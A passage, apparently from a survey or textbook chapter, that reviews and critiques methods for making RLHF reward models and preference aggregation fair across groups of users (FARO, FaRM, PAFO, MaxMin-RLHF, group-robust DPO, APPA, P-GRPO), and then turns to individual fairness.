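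FARO, a method by Choi and colleagues, adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training. It treats each preference pair as a yes-or-no classification, in which the model is right if it gives the preferred response the higher score. The designer can then use methods from research on fair classification to require demographic parity, equalised odds or parity among people who share an unrestricted attribute such as age.

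Counting right and wrong rankings causes a technical difficulty. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves every ranking as it was, so the count gives training no direction in which to improve. FARO instead uses the probability p that the model assigns to the preferred response, which changes smoothly. For demographic parity, the objective amounts to

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{0 \le \lambda_i \le R}\; L(\phi) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \lambda_i\,\big(|q_1(\phi) - q_i(\phi)| - \gamma_i\big)$$

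φ stands for the reward model's parameters, L is the usual prediction loss, qᵢ is the average p for group i, and γᵢ is the largest gap the designer allows between group i and group 1. The weights λᵢ work like the adjustable penalty weight described earlier, but cannot exceed R.

The algorithm trains the reward model with the weights fixed until the total loss almost stops falling, then adjusts the weights and repeats. After the last round, it averages the parameters from all the rounds.

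Choi and colleagues prove that the result meets the constraints up to a small slack, which shrinks with more rounds and more data. They state that a gap in average p is never smaller than the gap in correct rankings, but it can be. If p is 0.51 for every pair in A and 0.49 for every pair in B, the gap in p is only 0.02, but the model ranks all of A's pairs correctly and none of B's. The proof also assumes convexity, which does not hold for neural networks. As written, the algorithm starts each round from random parameters, and averaging networks trained from different random starts usually produces a poor network. In an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues allow the more practical choice of keeping the model from the round that performs best on separate data.

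Comparing every group with group 1, rather than comparing every pair, reduces the number of constraints for 40 groups from 780 to 39. The guarantee is weaker, however, because two groups on opposite sides of group 1 can differ by the sum of their tolerances. If group 1 has an average p of 0.70 and each tolerance is 0.05, group 2 can be at 0.75 and group 3 at 0.65, a gap of 0.10.

Halving the tolerances to 0.025 would guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 between any two groups, but it would also reject some acceptable models, such as one with group 1 at 0.65 and all the others at 0.69. A designer can avoid this by replacing group 1's value with a free number that training adjusts, and requiring every group to be within 0.025 of that number. No two groups can then differ by more than 0.05, and every model that meets the 0.05 limit passes for some value of the number.

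### Results on stereotypes and toxicity

In a task predicting employment from US census data, the parity constraint cut the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, but the equalised-odds gap stayed at 0.11.

For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to identify the person being asked about, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score measures how strongly the wrong answers lean toward the stereotype, and zero means no bias.

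| Bias on ambiguous questions | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Parity given an unrestricted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by about one point or less for Gemma and by up to 1.3 points for Qwen, and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3-Mini. However, the first column shows the original language model, while the others show reward models trained on PRISM with the constraints. There is no reward model trained on PRISM in the ordinary way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints and how much from the training itself.

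The researchers also measured toxicity on HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people. They generated ten answers to each prompt and used the reward model to choose one. With Gemma and the equalised-odds constraint, the chosen answers had 19% of the toxicity of ordinary answers, compared with 71% for the baseline. With the other two language models, the answers chosen by every constrained version had more than 90% of the toxicity of ordinary answers. These averages don't show whether the remaining toxicity falls evenly on different groups.

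### Whether a fair reward produces a fair policy

Choi and colleagues state a theorem that would justify working on the reward model. If developers train two language models from the same starting model with the same drift penalty, one on a fair reward and one on a plain reward, then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon$$

where Δ is the disparity of the trained policy and ε is the slack in the reward model's fairness. The proof starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, in which a larger lead in reward for one response gives it a larger lead in probability. The proof concludes that a smaller disparity in the reward must produce a smaller disparity in the policy.

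This conclusion doesn't follow, because the reward's disparity concerns how well the reward model predicts each group's recorded choices, while the policy's disparity concerns what the language model writes, which depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers and β is 1. For each group, the table shows the probability of the answer that group prefers.

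| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| Plain reward model's prediction | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Policy trained on the plain reward | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Fair reward model's prediction | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Policy trained on the fair reward | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

The plain reward model predicts group A's preferences more accurately, which happens to cancel the starting model's advantage for group B. Making the reward model equally accurate for both groups removes this offset, so the starting model's advantage for B reappears in the policy.

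The paper also bounds how much training can worsen a disparity. The policy's disparity is at most the starting model's plus √(2D), where D is the policy's drift from the starting model. A drift of 0.02 allows an increase of 0.2. A drift of 0.5 allows an increase of 1, which is the largest possible gap between two probabilities, so the bound is uninformative from that point on.

The experiments don't test the theorem either, although Choi and colleagues varied β and read the results as support for it. The procedure they describe doesn't train a language model on the reward. On BBQ the reward model scored the answer options directly, and on HolisticBias it picked from answers that the original model had already written.

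Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as Black or white, or as female or male, and used the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer. The reward model scored the same response about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and higher by about the same amount when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

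That constant did not affect the policy, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also earned a bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when scored with the prompt the model had written them for. This bonus does affect training, and it favours answers tailored to the person's race or gender. The starting model, which had learned from conversations that mentioned no people, treated the groups alike. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful but also made them differ more between groups.

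To counter this, Demir and colleagues took the answers written for one group, swapped the demographic words, and scored the edited answers under the other group's prompt, alongside the answers written for that group. Training then penalised any difference between the two sets' average scores. The penalty applies to the policy's own answers, so it doesn't rely on fairness carrying over from one model to another. This remedy and three others slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it.

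Image generators provide further evidence that reward models can pass on their biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that using image reward models to optimise a generator measurably shifted the demographics of the people in its pictures. It is harder to show that a fair reward leads to fair outputs. A single biased comparison between responses to the same prompt can mislead training, while a fair policy also needs a suitable starting model and a reward that measures the right benefit.

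### Equal scores instead of equal accuracy

After their audit, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called FaRM, which adjusts an existing reward model. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would. They then trained the reward model to give paired answers from different groups the same score, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their original values:

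$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two groups' answers to question x, and θ₀ stands for the original parameters. Both scores in each pair are for the same question, so the reward model's arbitrary constant for that question cancels.

The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a Gemma model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a Llama model. General ability also fell. On a standard benchmark, the Llama model lost 9.8 points on ordinary chat, 11.0 on difficult chat, 5.2 on safety and 8.4 on reasoning.

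Some of the narrowing may be levelling down. Without the second term, a reward model that gives every answer the same score would be a perfect solution, even though it would predict nobody's preferences. Moving partway towards such a model also narrows gaps. If agreement is 70% in A and 64% in B and both fall two fifths of the way to 50%, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, which is similar to the reduction in the experiment. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the model had predicted badly and fell slightly for some others, so levelling down is not the whole explanation. They also report a modest fall in overall agreement.

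FaRM also relies on GPT-4o to imitate how a Buddhist or a 60-year-old would answer. If its imitations of one group are worse written, the reward model can score the groups equally only by ignoring a real difference in quality.

"Reward fairness" can also mean something unrelated to groups of users. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use it for rewards that are spread evenly over different kinds of data, such as long and short answers or questions about helpfulness and harm. They note that this differs from the usual meaning, the absence of social bias. Their method reduces problems such as a preference for long answers.

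### Specialist models and distillation

A reward model can meet a constraint on accuracy across groups by predicting the majority's preferences less accurately. Zhao and colleagues designed PAFO to improve predictions for minority groups without making those for the majority worse. It trains a specialist model for each group and then combines them into one.

The method first trains a personalised reward model on everyone's data, and this model serves as the majority's specialist. For each minority group, further training on that group's data alone produces another specialist. A copy of one minority specialist then becomes the student. For each preference pair, the student learns to match both the recorded choice and the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives. This step is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

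Training on the specialists' probabilities gives larger updates to the groups where the student is further behind. Suppose B's specialist gives B's preferred answer a probability of 80% and the student gives it 40%, while A's specialist gives A's preferred answer 90% and the student gives it 85%. The update to the student's score is proportional to the difference, which is 0.40 for B and 0.05 for A. The paper's proof that such updates help every group assumes that the specialist is at least as confident in the recorded choice as the student is, which may not hold for every pair.

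Group labels are necessary only in training. The finished model receives a user's identity and some of their past choices. These are the percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
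| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

Compared with the plain model, PAFO improved accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM. On DSP, it more than doubled minority accuracy, while majority accuracy fell by only 0.04 points. Most of these gains came from user information, which P-RLHF also uses. On DSP, that information raised minority accuracy by 38 points, and the specialists and distillation added about 5 more.

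PAFO's lead over simple reweighting is less certain. The 15 minority users on Personal-LLM had 20 test pairs each, so the difference between 73.33% and 75.00% is five pairs out of 300. The researchers also tried extra weights of only 1.1 to 1.3 for the minority and chose among them mainly by the majority's accuracy. A larger weight might have helped the minority more, though perhaps while reducing the majority's accuracy further.

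The combined model is less accurate for the minority than the minority's specialist is. On Personal-LLM, that specialist, used alone, predicted 86.67% of the minority's choices but only 74.47% of the majority's. On DSP, it predicted 82.73% and 49.41%, respectively. Distilling the specialists into one model kept accuracy high for the majority and preserved about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority.

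The tests used the same simulated users in training and evaluation, and these users had stable preferences and known groups. A new user would have no learned representation, so the model would have to rely on their past choices. With real users, the designer would have to identify the minority groups before training specialists for them, and any small group the designer missed would stay in the majority's data.

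## Training one model for groups that want different things

Even if a reward model predicts every group's preferences perfectly, a language model that gives everyone the same answer can't fully satisfy groups that want different ones. For example, group A may prefer a direct answer to a prompt and group B a detailed one. Tailoring answers to each user avoids some of these conflicts but raises other problems, which the next section covers. When the groups have to share an answer, that answer depends on how training combines their preferences.

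### What pooled training learns

Standard training fits one reward model to everyone's preference pairs. In the earlier example where all of A preferred the direct answer and all of B the detailed one, the model's prediction settled at A's share of the data. A similar result holds when members of a group disagree among themselves. Let sᵢ be group i's share of the data, pᵢ the fraction of the group that prefers the first response in some pair, and q the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. The average prediction loss is

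$$L(q) = -\sum_i s_i\,\big[\,p_i \log q + (1-p_i)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \sum_i s_i\, p_i$$

so the model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. If 90% of A and 20% of B prefer the first response, and A supplies 80% of the data, q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Pooling averages how often people choose a response, which can differ from how much they gain by it. Suppose the groups' rewards for a direct answer and a detailed one differ as follows:

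| | Share of data | Lead of the direct answer | How often the group chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Group B | 20% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Weighted average | | −0.4 | 58.5% |

The detailed answer has the higher average reward, but the pooled model scores the direct answer 0.34 higher because people choose it 58.5% of the time. Once nearly everyone in group B rejects the direct answer, disliking it more strongly hardly changes how often people choose it.

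With three or more responses, one Bradley–Terry reward generally cannot reproduce the preferences of a mixture of groups. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They show that, with enough data, DPO raises the probability most for responses with the highest *Borda count*, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset.

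Their example has three equally common types of reader. The first gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average a reward of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first.

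The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers collected, and more data would not remove this effect. Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing only the mix of alternatives altered the ranking of the answers in 306 questions and the top answer in 136.

### Early evidence from unequal groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early proof that pooling preferences from several groups can make a model worse for some of them. The distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward is at least a constant times two factors: how much more unusual the group's preferences are than any other group's, and the share of the data that comes from everyone else. A second theorem uses this distance to derive the minimum reward the group loses when the policy is trained on the pooled reward rather than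 for that group alone. An earlier proof of the first result had a bug, according to the published paper.

This result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's label, "impossibility result", suggests. When two groups disagree, no shared policy can match the policy trained for each of them, so any rule for combining their rewards has a similar shortfall. The bound also guarantees nothing about two small groups that share the same unusual preferences, because neither is more unusual than the other.

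The experiments show the effect more directly. GPT-4 played human raters from two groups with different preferences, and Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of raters in the training data. They then measured how often a single reward model ranked each group's pairs correctly:

| Ratio of raters | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
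| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy has already happened at a ratio of 2:1, where its accuracy falls below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Raising the ratio to 10:1 lowers it by only another 0.07. This is because, under the averaging formula, when two groups are equally certain and want opposite things, the pooled ranking follows whichever group has more data, even if its lead is small.

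### One reward model per cluster

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, that first sorts the raters into clusters. It trains several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then trains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the main experiments, which used 60 simulated raters for training and two clusters, every rater was in the right cluster after the fourth round.

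Training then applies maximin. At each step, the algorithm computes the current policy's average reward under each cluster's reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual drift penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the language model Tulu2-7B with three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers to 50 prompts beat those of the original model. Each cell gives the percentage of wins by the first group's preferences and then by the second's:

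| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, 1:1 | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The second group gains 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 baseline, and the first group loses nothing. However, the paper describes clustering raters who were evenly divided between the groups, so the 1:1 baseline is the fairer comparison. The second group gains 2 to 8 points over that baseline, and a single win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points.

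In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Pooled training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. That is an improvement, but a review can easily be both short and positive, so the experiment did not test a conflict in which one group has to lose.

The accuracy of a cluster's reward model depends on the cluster's data, which is a problem for the groups that maximin should protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) identifies this as a drawback of MaxMin-RLHF when minority raters are scarce. It instead learns a representation that the groups' reward models share, so that a small group's model does not have to learn everything from that group's data.

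Gopinadh and colleagues tested the separation step alone in a method called PA-RLHF. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and collected 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. A separate reward model for each of three clusters raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. The gap between the best and worst group fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and no group lost:

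| Group, as the paper labels it | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

These figures are weak evidence that majorities dominate, because the three groups had equal numbers of raters and the pooled baseline did worse than guessing. Gopinadh and colleagues used simple logistic regressions as reward models and did not train a language model with them, so their result is only about predicting what each group wants.

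### Weighting groups by their losses

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds the priority for badly served groups into DPO. The method computes the DPO loss for each group, which is high when the language model predicts the group's choices badly, and minimises the largest one. It keeps a weight for every group, multiplies it by an exponential of the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so groups whose losses stay high gain weight over repeated updates. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, one update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60.

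Minimising only the worst loss can harm everyone else, so Ramesh and colleagues also give a version with a trade-off parameter χ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_i \mu_i L_i + \chi \max_i L_i$$

Here Lᵢ is group i's loss and μᵢ is a fixed weight that the designer chooses. At χ = 0 the formula is a weighted average, and at χ = 1 only the worst-off group counts. With two groups and equal μᵢ, the worse-off group gets total weight (1 + χ)/2, so the formula is generalised Gini welfare applied to losses. Applied to the utilities in the running example, it selects R when χ is between 0 and 1/3, and Q when χ is higher. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

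Ramesh and colleagues tested the worst-case version on Gemma-2B, using a variant of DPO and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. It gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 examples, compared with 309 for China. The starting model did worst on these two groups, so the method corrected for difficulty as well as for scarce data. The researchers report no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

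Ramesh and colleagues' method solves an easier problem than the one facing groups A and B, because each prompt names the user's group, so the model can learn one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. They prove that in this setting, with an unrestricted policy, the robust objective and the ordinary one have the same optimum. The group weights matter because real models have limited capacity, data and training time.

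### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A designer who rejects maximin and maximizes average reward over users also needs to know something about the raters. In the example of the direct and detailed answers, A and B together chose the direct answer 58.5% of the time, though the detailed one had the higher average reward. If every user instead gave the direct answer a reward 0.34 higher than the detailed one, people would still choose it 58.5% of the time, but it would now have the higher average reward. The designer can't distinguish these two cases using only anonymous comparisons of this pair, however many they collect.

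Shirali and colleagues prove this in general. If there are at least two responses and two types of user, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous data, whatever continuous function links rewards to choices. A dataset without rater identifiers is therefore unsuitable for maximin, and also for maximising average benefit when users disagree.

Even two choices linked to the same rater help reveal how much people's rewards vary. If each person judges the same pair twice, independently, both choices favour the direct answer 42.8% of the time when A and B disagree, but only 34.3% of the time when everyone shares the same weak preference. Shirali and colleagues use this variation to correct the DPO loss. Their correction is approximate, but it moved the policy towards the best one in a synthetic test with three types of user.

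With labels from every type of user on every pair, an exact method exists. Let Δᵤ be the lead that type u gives to response y₁ over y₂, and suppose the types are equally common. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{all types prefer } y_1)}{P(\text{all types prefer } y_2)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

so the unanimous choices reveal the sum of the leads, and hence the average. If two types have leads of 1 and −3, they agree on only 29% of occasions, but those favour y₂ by 7.4 to 1, which is e². The obvious drawback is that the method throws away the other 71%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard all disagreements.

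They tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B with real prompts and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To build the dataset, they kept drawing simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. As a more practical option, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the result to label the data.

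Shirali and colleagues also argue that the average is the right target, because maximin depends on the zero point of each group's utility scale, which preference data don't determine. This argument rules out maximin only for a designer with no other evidence about benefit. They accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

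### Adaptive weights

*APPA* tries to keep the protection of maximin without ignoring every group but one. The central server, which receives only the groups' scores for the language model's answers, keeps a running average for each group and calculates the group's weight from it:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

where hᵢ is group i's running average, between 0 and 1. Averages of 0.80 and 0.78 give weights of 45% and 55%. Averages of 0.8 and 0.6 give 12% and 88%, so the rule is close to maximin when one group is far behind.

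The scores are then combined by taking the logarithm of the average of exp(αᵢrᵢ), where αᵢ is group i's weight and rᵢ is its score for an answer. With two groups weighted 0.5 each, an answer that scores 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other gets 0.27, while an answer that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.25. The formula can therefore prefer the more unequal answer on a single question, and only the weights give priority to badly served groups.

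The experiments used three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and two collections of real survey answers. The groups were countries in one and US demographic groups in the other. A separate model predicted each group's answers to fill gaps in the surveys, so the rewards came from these predictions rather than from people judging the output. The table shows how well Gemma-2-2B learned to rank survey answers as each group would, on a scale from 0 to 1:

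| Training | Countries, average | Countries, worst | US groups, average | US groups, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.255 |
| Plain average | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.518 | 0.309 |
| Minimum | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| *APPA* | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.315 |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group, from 0.359 with training on the plain average to 0.461. But training on the plain average had left the worst-served country below its level in the original model, and the improvement over that level is 6%. Among the US groups, the three rules gave the worst group almost equal scores, and the plain average had the best overall score. For the other two models, the minimum rule gave the worst-off US group a slightly higher score than *APPA* did on this task.

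Although the minimum rule was designed to raise the minimum, it did not produce the highest minimum for the countries. A likely reason is that the rule uses the lowest group score on each question, while the table reports the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. If Nigeria is worst off on one question and Germany on the next, the rule works against a bad result on each question instead of raising one country's average. MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards, which is closer to what the table measures.

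### Normalising rewards within a batch

The training algorithm can also bias the result. Demir and colleagues' experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "group" means a batch of sampled answers, not a group of users. GRPO converts the rewards in each batch to z-scores, so answers that score above the batch's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours the majority when some users are harder to please. Suppose a batch holds two answers for each group:

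| Answer | Reward | Normalised within the batch | Normalised within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's better answer | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| A's worse answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1 |
| B's better answer | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |
| B's worse answer | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1 |

Normalising within the batch makes A's worse answer more likely and B's better answer less likely. P-GRPO corrects this by normalising each answer's reward against the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the same group of users. The full history keeps these estimates stable even when a batch contains few members of a small group.

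This explanation holds only if answers for different users share a batch. In the usual form of GRPO, which the paper's equations also use, every answer in a batch responds to one user's prompt, so a constant difference in reward between groups cancels. The main remaining difference between the two methods is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a single batch, while P-GRPO divides by the typical spread for that user's group.

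Wang and colleagues tested the repair on several tasks with Qwen3 and Gemma models. In the main one, Qwen3-8B predicted which film a person would watch next, using the real histories of about 6,000 people whom an algorithm had sorted into ten clusters. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst cluster:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
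| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy more than fairness, since the gap fell by only 1.2 points. Clustering users at random gave no benefit, so the method depends on sorting them well. The prompt also included each user's profile and history, which let the model make different predictions for different people.

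### When a small or noisy group steers the model

Maximin ignores group size. If group B in the running example shrank from 20% of users to 0.1%, the rule would still select Q over P, even though 999 people would lose three points for every one who gained two.

Defenders of maximin can answer that a small group's claim is as strong as a large group's. That is persuasive when the lowest utility means serious harm, such as dangerous medical advice, and much less so when it means a slightly dull playlist. A guaranteed minimum for every group protects against serious harm without letting a tiny group determine everything above that minimum. Generalised Gini welfare, or a χ below 1, also limits how much other groups can lose for a small gain to the worst off.

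Noise in the ratings also causes a problem for group robust preference optimisation. In the earlier case where 90% of A's raters agree on each pair but only 60% of B's do, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. The algorithm will keep adding weight to B even though the model can't improve on that group, and the model's predictions for A will get worse.

Mo and Tang's remedy is to compare each group with its own best model, which would count only the avoidable loss. The trade-off parameter χ also helps by limiting the noisy group's weight. With two groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.4, that weight can't exceed 70%.

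Ahmed and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to noise in the preference data. Their policy must do well against any competing policy under every set of preference probabilities close to the recorded ones. In tests on summaries, language-model judges preferred it to an unprotected version in five of six configurations. The method keeps a narrow, accidental majority in the data from deciding the answer, but it does not replace protection for groups. If pooled data split 80 to 20 on a pair, the set of allowed probabilities must be fairly wide (a radius of at least 0.22 in the paper's measure) before it includes even a tie.

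### When groups exaggerate

A rule that helps whichever group reports the lowest benefit gives groups a reason to understate their benefit. In the running example, maximin selects Q, which gives group A 6. If A understates all its utilities by 4, the rule selects R, and A's actual utility rises to 8. If A understates them by 6, the rule selects P, which gives A 9 and reduces group B, the group maximin was supposed to protect, from 5 to 3.

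In *APPA*, the groups calculate their own scores, so a group could gain weight by reporting a lower score than its real one. If there are only two groups and both have a running average of 0.8, one could report 0.6 and raise its weight from 50% to 88%. *APPA*'s experiments did not include dishonest groups.

Dropping maximin does not remove the problem. Under the average over users, B could get its favourite policy, Q, by reporting every benefit as more than eight times its true size. Under pooled training, a group gains influence by supplying more comparisons. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, any rule that picks one from people's rankings without using chance either lets someone gain by misreporting or lets one person dictate the result.

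Designers can still make misreporting harder. If they measure each group's gain over a fixed starting model, any constant that a group subtracts from all its scores cancels out, so A's trick would fail. A would have to distort the differences between policies instead, which is riskier because a wrong guess can produce a policy that A likes less. Preference pairs don't let raters state a level of benefit, and paid raters who answer a few dozen questions have little reason to plan a strategy. The risk is greater when a company, a government or an organised community reports on behalf of its members. The designer then needs evidence that the group does not control, such as independent grading of the same answers, before giving the group more weight because of a low score.

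## Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

A group's average utility can rise while some of its members get almost nothing, and a reward based only on group averages does not reflect this. *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly, whatever their group. A designer can often improve group and individual fairness together, but improving one can also damage the other.

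### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard definition. A system M gives each person x a probability of every possible outcome, and a measure d(x, y) sets how far apart two people are for the task at hand. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

where D is the difference between their outcome probabilities. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines two college applicants with similar grades and test scores, one of them from a less wealthy family. Their distance is 0.01, but the system gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other a 70% chance. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times the limit.

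The definition uses probabilities because firm cutoffs usually violate it. Suppose a service sends every query with a complexity score above 0.5 to its stronger model. Queries that score 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.02, but their probabilities of reaching the stronger model are 0 and 1. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out that when people's features vary continuously, the only deterministic rules that satisfy the definition give everyone the same decision. Sending each query to the stronger model with a probability equal to its score would satisfy the definition, but two users with identical queries could then get different models by chance.

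A designer can turn the definition into a penalty on pairs of users or prompts:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\max\big\{0,\;|u(x)-u(x')| - d(x,x')\big\}\Big]$$

Here J is the ordinary expected reward, u(x) is the benefit the policy gives to user x, and d is now in units of benefit. Suppose two pupils ask the same arithmetic question, one of them in a dialect, and the designer sets their distance at 0.5. If they get benefits of 8 and 5, the difference is 3 and the excess is 2.5. The penalty compares benefits rather than wording because two equally good answers may share few words. Demir and colleagues' penalty, which used pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, is close to the case where d is zero.

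With 10,000 users there are about 50 million pairs, so training has to sample them. The penalty can also reward levelling down, since it vanishes if the better-served pupil's benefit drops from 8 to 5.5. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a useful definition should identify who is worse off in each unfair pair, which the original does not. An advantage over group measures, they note, is that two people are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness, so a user can complain by pointing to one other user. No fixed number of cases can prove a gap between group averages.

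Reuel and Ma describe related rules for reinforcement learning. The strictest forbids the system from choosing one action more often than another unless the first has a higher long-term value. If the actions are musicians to recommend, the best policy already obeys this rule. But the system must also obey it while still learning which musicians are better, and this can make learning take exponentially long. A looser rule allows faster learning because it only forbids favoring substantially worse actions. Another rule, *calibrated fairness*, requires the system to choose each option as often as that option is likely to be the best. A musician with a 60% chance of being the better match gets 60% of the plays instead of all of them.

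### Who decides which people are similar

All these pairwise comparisons depend on the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Ben-David and colleagues say the definition in a way "outsources" the problem of fairness to whoever chooses the measure.

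The choice is harder with a chatbot because how similar two users are depends on the aspect of the answer. A nurse and a worried parent who ask how to lower a child's fever need equally accurate facts, so their distance should be close to zero for accuracy, but it can be larger for vocabulary. A ready-made measure, such as the distance between a language model's numerical representations of two prompts, can be misleading. If the model places dialect far from standard English, d will be large for exactly the pairs that the penalty should protect.

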